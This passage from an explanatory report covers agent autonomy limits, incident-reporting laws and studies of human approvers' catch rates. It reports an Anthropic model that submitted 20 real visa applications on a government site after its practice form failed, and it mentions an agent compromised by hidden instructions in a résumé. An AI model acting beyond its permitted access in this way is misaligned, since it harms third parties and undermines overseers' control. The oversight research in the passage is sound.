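Another approach is to score each agent and let the score decide how strictly the company tests it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scheme of this kind for financial institutions. The impact score, I, runs from 1 for an agent that only looks up information to 10 for one that can trade or grant credit without confirmation. The autonomy score, A, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score, T, adds half a point for each tool that only reads internal data, one point for each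 that reads outside data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, up to a maximum of 20. The overall score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in Tier 1, which has the strictest tests, and one that scores below 15.2 is in Tier 3. In the paper's example, an agent that executes trades has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, which gives it a score of 35.2. An agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores only 9.2, because the tool score is capped so that a long list of harmless tools can't raise an agent's tier.

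Suppose the retailer gives its outage agent an impact score of 8 and a tool score of 12. Its autonomy score is 4, because routine actions go unreviewed and exceptional ones go to a person. The total is 24.0, which puts the agent in Tier 2. If the retailer stopped notifying the duty manager, autonomy would rise to 5 and the total to 28.8, in Tier 1. If a person had to approve every action, autonomy would fall to 1 and the total to 9.6, in Tier 3.

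That drop to Tier 3 shows a weakness in the scheme. When autonomy is 1, the highest possible score is 14, so an agent whose actions all need approval is always in Tier 3, however much harm it could do. Agents in that tier need only basic output checks. If the reviewer is as weak as the one who catches 13.6% of wrong actions, most of the agent's mistakes will go through, and the company will have tested the agent less because it relied on the reviewer. The retailer should lower the autonomy score because of an approval step only after measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

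The score doesn't produce a dollar limit, so someone still has to choose one for each tier. The inputs are also judgments. A business manager picks the impact score, and the chief risk officer countersigns it. The researchers tested the scheme only on 17 simulated agents.

A simpler scheme is based on whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, uses these two criteria to sort tasks into four levels, from an agent that only assists to one that runs by itself. At the software company PostHog, an agent approves code changes but passes any change containing certain listed words to a person. The two-criteria scheme seems a good fit for code, but it ignores how much money is involved. A $20 refund and a $20,000 refund may be equally easy to check and equally hard to get back.

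### Replit's "self-driving company"

Replit, whose software builds applications from users' descriptions, has handed much of its own work to agents without publishing any monetary limit. It described this in an essay, "The Self-Driving Company", which Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates to July 16. Michalewski attributes the essay to Amjad Masad, Replit's co-founder and chief executive, and Scott Kennedy.

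In The AI Daily Brief's *The Self-Driving Company* (2026), the podcast's host reads aloud an essay about Replit's use of agents to investigate outages, review code, analyse business data, sort support tickets and research potential customers. An agent takes a goal from a person, does the work, checks the result, and hands over when it needs human judgment. In code review, an agent rates the risk of each change and calls in a second human reviewer only when necessary. This has cut the time people spend on reviews by 30%. In customer support, an agent either answers the ticket or sends it to an engineer with a summary of what it found.

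In Platformer's interview *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Masad described how agents hand software changes over to people. When someone reports a bug, an employee can tell an agent to fix it, and the agent prepares a change for the company to accept. Engineers look at code only when it is about to go live, and Replit is automating more of that review. The threshold combines a stage of the work, deployment, with the agent's own estimate of risk.

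Neither the essay nor the interview gives a cost above which an agent must stop or ask for approval. The essay describes access policies and logs of what agents do, but mentions cost controls only as something Replit is still building for customers. Masad told Platformer that with products like Replit's, one request might cost $10, $20 or a customer's whole monthly allowance, and that he had trained a model to predict the price. Without a prediction like that, a company can't easily ask for approval before an expensive task begins.

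According to the essay, Replit's engineers contributed 5.8 times as much code in late June as in early January, partly because the company had hired more of them, while the number of incidents stayed flat. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a company that sells agents. They also don't include the cost of each incident, and one expensive outage could outweigh many small improvements. Replit's approach would be riskier for refunds because the retailer usually can't get its money back, whereas engineers can usually reverse a bad code change.

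### Raising a limit

Companies that discuss their limits mostly describe starting with low ones. Soren Godfrey, an executive at the advertising group Omnicom, said that the most sophisticated buyers try agents on low-risk work and build trust before letting them make budget decisions (Brinsa, 2026, *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*). Lauren Wetzel, an executive at the advertising group WPP, similarly told Index Exchange (2026), an advertising exchange, that people run the checks at first and decide over time what is ready for automation.

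The Ad Context Protocol lets a company test a limit before enforcing it. In audit mode, the company can see what a threshold would have blocked while purchases go ahead as usual. The retailer could test a $500 refund limit this way for two weeks. If the limit would have stopped 90 refunds a day and the retailer's one reviewer can check 48, the retailer would find out before any customers had to wait.

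A company needs a comparison before it can use performance figures to justify a higher limit. An executive at the agency dentsu said that an advertising agent had improved the cost per booking by about 40% in a trial. Brinsa points out that the published account doesn't give the number of campaigns, their dates or what they were compared with. The improvement could have come from the agent, the season or a better advertisement.

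Companies can raise a limit for a good reason and leave it high after the reason has gone. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) suggests listing each kind of work that security agents do, with how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. With an expiry date, the retailer's higher Christmas refund limit would lapse in January unless somebody renewed it.

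The Ad Context Protocol also makes it harder to remove human review. Companies can't switch it off for campaigns that involve housing, lending, employment or medicines. To switch it off for other campaigns, Rijo reports, they need an approver's email address, an approval less than 24 hours old and a written reason of at least 20 characters. A few words are enough to meet that minimum, so the rule mainly ensures that there is a record of who approved the decision.

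### Lowering a limit after an error or a model update

A single error can greatly lower the dollar limit up to which an agent should act without review. Suppose people have checked 1,000 refund proposals and found no errors, so the error rate is unlikely to be above 0.3%. If each review costs $15 and catches 80% of mistakes, the break-even formula gives a limit of $6,250. If one of the 1,000 proposals turns out to be wrong, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.47%, and the limit falls to about $4,000.

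The retailer's response should depend more on what caused the errors than on how many there were. A lower limit may be enough if a customer sent a convincing fake photograph, but if the agent misread the returns policy, the retailer should stop every copy of the agent until it has fixed the problem.

Updates to the underlying model are harder to notice because the vendor may choose the date. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its model changes, discard the old record of its normal behaviour, and let it return only after it passes its tests again. This is strict, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that one version's record may be a poor guide to the next. But suspending the outage agent just before a holiday sale would be costly. Where the vendor allows it, the retailer should keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Otherwise, it should start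 the new version on a low limit.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose reducing an agent's freedom before anything goes wrong. Their software compares the agent's recent written reasoning with samples from its tests. If the difference passes an alarm level, a person reads some of the recent reasoning. If the difference exceeds one and a half times that level, or stays high for too long, the software suspends the agent. In their simulation, a badly calibrated alarm flagged about 90% of the Tier 1 agents that were behaving normally. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so a steady result doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

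### Whether small actions are evidence about large ones

The argument for earned autonomy is that a company gets evidence from its own work, and the mistakes along the way do little damage. This argument is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Diya Jolly, chief product and technology officer of the accounting-software company Xero, as saying that agents can "go pretty far" on such tasks because a company can easily test the results. She thinks it is much harder to remove people from decisions that need judgment.

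A record of correct $40 refunds, however long, does not show how the agent would handle a $4,000 refund. The larger refund may involve a business customer, an unusual contract or a thief who has prepared carefully, and the agent may never have dealt with any of these.

An approval gate can provide some of the missing evidence. While a person still reviews large refunds, the retailer can record what the agent proposed and whether it was right. But large refunds are rare. Supporting a $5,000 limit takes about 800 checks without an error, and a retailer that sees five refunds of that size a month would need more than 13 years to collect them. By then it would have changed the agent's model many times. For payments like these, the retailer should base the limit on how much it can afford to lose, and accept that it may never have enough evidence to raise the limit.

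The objection is weaker when a large action consists of many small ones. Restarting 200 servers means repeating the same step 200 times. The outage agent could restart five, check that the website still works, and continue in small groups. Its record on single servers is then fairly good evidence of how it will handle all 200, if it can stop after the first group that causes a problem.

### A person in every task

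Some executives don't think agents should ever earn full autonomy. Elizabeth Harden, head of biddable strategy and activation at WPP Media, WPP's media-buying arm, said on a panel that humans should be in the loop for every task. Brinsa reported her remarks in November 2026. Her view is hard to reconcile with that of Wetzel, her colleague at WPP, who expects people to decide over time which checks to automate. At a panel that New Digital Age covered, Stefan Kozel of the advertising-technology company Nexxen said that trust can grow, but that matters such as brand safety (keeping advertisements away from harmful content) will always need people.

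Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference in June 2026 that the company handles trillions of transactions and will never have enough people to put one in every loop, according to Oreskovic. Reviewing a trillion transactions at one second each would take one person about 139,000 working years.

Harden and Maybury may disagree less than they seem to, because one task can include many transactions. In the arrangement Harden described, one agent builds an advertising campaign, another checks it against the rules, and a person who understands the campaign's aims gives final approval. After that, software may place thousands of bids without further approval. Brinsa suggests testing whether the campaign can go live before the person approves it, and whether the system requires new approval after a significant change. The buying platform should also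 enforce the campaign's budget, since the approver won't see the individual bids.

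## Laws that set a loss or severity at which someone must be told

The retailer can choose when the outage agent should message the duty manager, but some laws specify when a company must tell a regulator or its investors. The deadlines are short, and some thresholds count losses that haven't happened yet. A company under one of these laws needs an internal threshold well below the legal one, so its staff have time to work out what happened and whether they must report it.

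Most of these laws wouldn't apply to an ordinary online shop. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers many more industries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents count for digital businesses such as cloud providers and online marketplaces. An online shop could be covered by NIS2 if it let other traders sell on its website. In the United States, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K applies to public companies. The EU AI Act's main rules on serious incidents apply to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most powerful AI models.

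| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | An incident affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that may lead to data loss or meets two of six thresholds, one of which is €100,000 in costs | The national financial supervisor | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
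| NIS2 implementing regulation | Any one of several criteria, including a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | The national cybersecurity response team or authority | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, and a fuller notice within 72 hours |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges to be material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that judgement |
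| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
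| RAISE Act | A similar safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The retailer's refund agent is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

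### Why staff need to know sooner

Suppose a payment company's service fails completely at a cost of €200 a minute. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets DORA's criteria for a major incident. A failure meets one threshold as soon as it affects more than 10% of the clients using a service, and another when a critical service has been down for more than two hours. This incident is major after two hours, when it has cost €24,000, and the company has to report it long before the cost reaches €100,000. An internal alarm set at that amount would go off 8 hours and 20 minutes into the failure, more than six hours after the incident became major.

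The cost test includes expected costs, because it covers costs that "have exceeded or are likely to exceed" €100,000. If engineers conclude after half an hour that the repair will take ten hours, the expected cost is €120,000 and the company already meets two thresholds, though it has spent only €6,000. However, a €150,000 loss that affects no critical service isn't a major incident under these rules.

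DORA's list of costs is broader than the Basel Committee's. It includes lost revenue as well as overtime, legal advice and compensation to customers, but excludes insurance premiums and later upgrades. A firm may not subtract money it recovers.

Small incidents can also add up to a reportable one. If two incidents within six months have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident, most firms must treat them as one major incident. For example, if an agent's faulty setting causes outages of a critical service in March and June, each costing €60,000, the combined cost is €120,000, and the firm may have to report the pair even if neither outage was major. The firm must check for such patterns every month, but it can't do so if the agent repaired both outages by itself and the firm keeps records only of incidents above €100,000.

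Early estimates are often too low, which is another reason for a margin. If a company's first estimate can be as little as a fifth of the final loss, it should tell its compliance staff about any incident estimated above €20,000 when the legal threshold is €100,000, or above €100,000 when the threshold is €500,000. The company can find a suitable ratio by comparing first estimates with final costs in its past incidents. These internal thresholds determine only who should look at an incident, so a false alarm just takes up some staff time.

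### Fixed amounts and materiality

A fixed amount is easy to put into software because a program can compare the estimated loss with €500,000 and alert the company's lawyers. Two people with the same estimate will also get the same answer. Springlex's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), a copy of the NIS2 provision, covers an incident that "has caused or is capable of causing" such a loss, so the program must estimate possible losses as well as add up those that have already occurred.

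The drawback is that a fixed amount takes little account of a company's size. NIS2's alternative of 5% of turnover lowers the threshold only for companies with turnover below €10 million. For all larger companies, the threshold is €500,000.

Under American securities law, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test adjusts to the size of the company and can include harm that is hard to price, such as the theft of a product design. A percentage of profit is only a starting point, as it is for errors in the accounts. An agent can collect the facts, but it would be unwise to let it decide whether an incident is material, since that depends on what the company has told investors and what they care about.

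The two approaches also start their deadlines at different points. A recital to the NIS2 implementing regulation treats a company as aware once a prompt initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that a significant incident occurred. Under the SEC's rule, the four business days begin when the company decides the incident is material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data vendor sec-api.io, notes that discovery, decision and filing may be days or weeks apart. To stop companies from putting off the decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery.

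It is less clear when a company becomes aware of something that only its agent has noticed. Suppose an agent detects a data leak on Friday night and nobody reads its message until Monday. The company could argue that the deadline for giving notice runs from Monday. A regulator might answer that the company had put the agent in charge of detecting leaks and then ignored it. A company would be safer counting from when the agent sent its message, so someone has to be available to read it at the weekend.

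Opponents of the SEC's rule have petitioned to rescind Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses to the petition. The law firm Morrison Foerster still described the four-day requirement as current in *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, which a law journal republished in February 2026.

### One incident under NIS2 and the SEC's rule

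We assume the retailer is a US public company, runs a marketplace with European customers, and has annual turnover of €60 million and pre-tax profit of €2 million. For simplicity, we also assume one euro is worth one dollar.

At nine on Monday morning, the outage agent fixes a fault by restoring an old copy of a database, which deletes some of the weekend's paid orders. Staff find out at once because the retailer requires immediate notice of any deletion of customer data.

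At 10 a.m., staff think 4,000 orders are missing. Each costs about €50 to fix, so their first estimate is €200,000. By 3 p.m. they have found 11,000 missing orders, and the estimate has risen to €550,000.

For NIS2, 5% of the retailer's turnover is €3 million, so the lower threshold of €500,000 applies, and the incident exceeds it. Springlex's *Article 11 Significant incidents with regard to providers of online marketplaces* (2024) has further criteria for marketplaces, some based on whether the incident affects more than 5% of the marketplace's EU users and others on whether someone acted maliciously. If the lost orders belong to only 3% of users and the cause was a mistake, the incident must be reported only because of the financial loss.

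If the retailer became aware at 3 p.m. on Monday, it must send an early warning by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notice by 3 p.m. on Thursday, and a final report within a month of the fuller notice. A cautious company would count the deadlines from 10 a.m. on Monday, because the incident could already have caused a loss above €500,000 even though the first estimate was lower. If staff had waited for an estimate above €500,000 before telling the lawyers, they would have lost five of the first 24 hours.

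Under the SEC's rule, the retailer first has to decide whether this was a cybersecurity incident. The SEC said when it adopted the rule in 2023 that accidents can qualify. The loss is more than a quarter of the year's profit, so the retailer would probably judge it material. If its executives reach that decision on Wednesday, the filing is due the following Tuesday. According to Morrison Foerster, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

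A loss can meet one regime's threshold but not the other's. A marketplace with €2 billion in profit would have to report a €550,000 loss under NIS2, but its investors would hardly notice. If the retailer had lost €300,000, the loss would be below the NIS2 amount but would equal 15% of its profit, so it might well be material to investors.

The missing orders also contain names and addresses, so the retailer has to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires a company to report a breach of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. There is no minimum financial loss, so a leak of 300 customers' addresses could require a report even if it costs the retailer nothing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing this duty.

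### Whether a person has to decide first

These reporting duties do not specify who should approve an agent's action. Two other EU rules concern human involvement, but neither requires a person to approve every automated action.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risk, context and autonomy. For most high-risk systems, a person "on the loop" with a working stop control could be enough.

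Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is an exception. A company may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. The law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. It probably covers software that ranks the retailer's job applicants, but not its refund and outage agents. If the retailer used ranking software, it would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and tell the software's provider immediately about any serious incident.

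The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 may therefore not yet bind a company, even if the original date has passed.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Otherwise, someone at the company must make the decision before it takes effect.

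When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the affected person has the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The company therefore needs staff who can reverse the decision, but they don't have to approve it in advance.

Refusing a $40 refund probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing the account of someone who earns a living on the retailer's marketplace might. A refund limit wouldn't cover account closures, so the retailer should add a rule that sends those to a person.

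The reviewer has to be able to change the outcome. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a decision can still fall under Article 22 if the human step is only a token one. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. If the retailer's employee approves every closure the agent suggests without looking at the evidence, the retailer will struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

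### The American commitments on internal controls

The United States has no general federal requirement for AI developers to disclose incidents (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

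The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

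The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. The commitments as published set no loss or severity at which a company must stop a model, ask a person or tell the government. The companies could put such thresholds in their January standards, but the published wording doesn't require them to.

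An incident that came to light in October shows how hard it would be to choose a threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The direct cost was close to zero, so the incident would not have met any financial threshold. It probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53 either, since nobody was hurt.

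Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is designing a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. Developers have a deadline but no threshold, so until reportable incidents are defined, each company has to decide for itself what is serious enough to report.

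These reports would go to the government, not to the businesses that use the models. If the retailer wants to be told when the model behind its refund agent starts ignoring instructions elsewhere, it should ask the vendor for a contractual notice clause with its own definition of an incident and deadline.

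## Whether people asked for approval catch the errors

Requiring approval prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices a problem with the request. Researchers have begun testing whether people catch bad actions by AI agents, and in most experiments the reviewers let a large share through.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest test, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compares two modes of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. In manual mode, the agent asks the programmer for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) reviews the commands instead.

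Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

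| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped, but only 5% of those it allowed. They mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught, so they weren't making up for its gaps.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many routine requests.

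In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Approving 97% of prompts isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. Programmers may also reject a safe plan just to get a different approach. The planted commands are better evidence of whether people catch errors, because all of them should have been rejected.

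The study calls for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful if it interrupts people less. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command couldn't have damaged their own work. In a separate comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. But a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

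Only a very large bias could account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the 13.6% may not apply to the retailer, because a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is doing something else, while checking refunds is a refund reviewer's main task.

### Other tests of people supervising agents

Other researchers have found higher catch rates in smaller studies. Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor traces where a file's contents came from, also asked 80 volunteers to review requests. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe ones.

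Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these. Some of the misses may not have been mistakes, since 88% of this group allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be happy with. The group stopped 68% of the other six.

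| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% with an ordinary prompt |
| Yan | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% |

The studies differ in their participants, their tasks and how common the bad requests were. Still, a reviewer who has just refused three requests has a reason to read the fourth, which Anthropic's testers did not have.

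People do worst when they aren't expecting to review anything. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as choosing a job candidate when one résumé contained hidden instructions. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

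People can still miss most errors when review is their whole job. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which doctors checking AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

### Rare errors and repeated alarms

Psychologists have known since at least the 2000s that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect has been found in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. If 2% of the retailer's refund proposals are wrong, its reviewer is looking for a rarer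 target than the students were.

Hospitals have a related problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. Earlier studies found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined records of 112 clinicians from 2010 to 2013. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

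These figures are old, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, still reports override rates that can reach 90% or more. An override isn't always an error, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*).

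Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new reminder in the months after it was introduced. The number of alerts and how often they were repeated had more effect on responses. This suggests that the retailer would gain less from redesigning the approval screen every few months than from removing duplicate requests. If the outage agent sends six requests about the same backup provider in one night, the duty manager should receive them as a single request with a time limit and a spending cap.

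### When a weak check justifies more automation

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticizes laws that let governments use an algorithm if a person oversees it. If people can't oversee the algorithm as the law intends, the requirement reduces scrutiny of it without fixing its underlying problems.

Green wrote about governments, before companies had agents like today's, but a company can make the same mistake. Suppose the retailer would never let its agent pay $5,000 refunds alone, but allows them because an employee approves each one. If that employee stops only one bad refund in seven, the retailer has taken on most of the risk it meant to avoid. A hard cap of $500 with no approval step would have been safer.

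The objection holds only if reviewers can't catch the errors, which is a reason to measure the catch rate before relying on it. Several changes might raise that rate.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking less often is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used a model to classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, but only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day could ask about the eight irreversible ones and let the rest go ahead. It would still need rules for reversible actions that do a lot of damage before anyone reverses them.

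Users who have no sensible way to reduce the number of prompts tend to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks.

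Experienced users also move from approving actions to watching them. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users would have caught.

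Asking less often didn't raise the catch rate in Yan's experiment. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet these participants blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Fatigue may also not have been much of a problem, since the experiment had only 18 actions.

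Combining many small decisions into a larger one is more promising, because it gives the reviewer more to think about. The duty manager could approve a plan to use the backup provider until seven, spend at most $12,500 and leave the database alone. The system would then have to enforce those terms.

### Better evidence in the request

Reviewers often approve a command without being able to tell what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

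Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the same kinds of request. The first, an ordinary prompt, gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Median time |
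|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the gain came from giving reviewers the information at all. The further gain from assembling it could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers did no better with the assembled version than with the log.

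Better evidence also made people refuse more safe requests, which matters when nearly all requests are safe. Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 refund proposals and 20 are wrong. At the rates in the table, people given the assembled evidence instead of the short description would stop about six more wrong refunds but also refuse about 57 more correct ones. That could be a good trade for $5,000 refunds but a bad one for $40 refunds. The gain might be even smaller in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and the researchers expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

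A clearer display can also make reviewers too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display of an agent's work helped 12 participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. They often justified a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

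This is another reason to show reviewers evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the carrier's delivery record next to a customer's refund claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether the company could undo the action.

### Planted cases and second approvers

The retailer can use planted errors to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their catch rate. Epping and colleagues tested this on an online platform where 290 people labelled pictures of blood cells for prize money. A third of the pictures were test cases, and participants learned the right answer after each one. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other pictures throughout. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test cases from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other pictures too, but they also raised more false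 alarms.

At this ratio, a reviewer with 48 real refund requests a day would also have to check 24 planted ones, half of them wrong. At ten minutes each, the planted requests would add four hours of work. The retailer could instead run a short session of planted requests each morning, though nobody has shown that the effect would last until the afternoon. It should still measure the catch rate with occasional unannounced planted requests.

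Whether adding approvers stops more bad actions depends on how their votes are combined. Suppose each reviewer independently stops 13.6% of bad actions. If any one reviewer can refuse an action, two reviewers stop about 25% and three stop about 36%. If three reviewers decide by majority, they stop only about 5%, because at least two have to notice the same problem. Epping and colleagues found this effect of majority voting in the student data, where a majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did.

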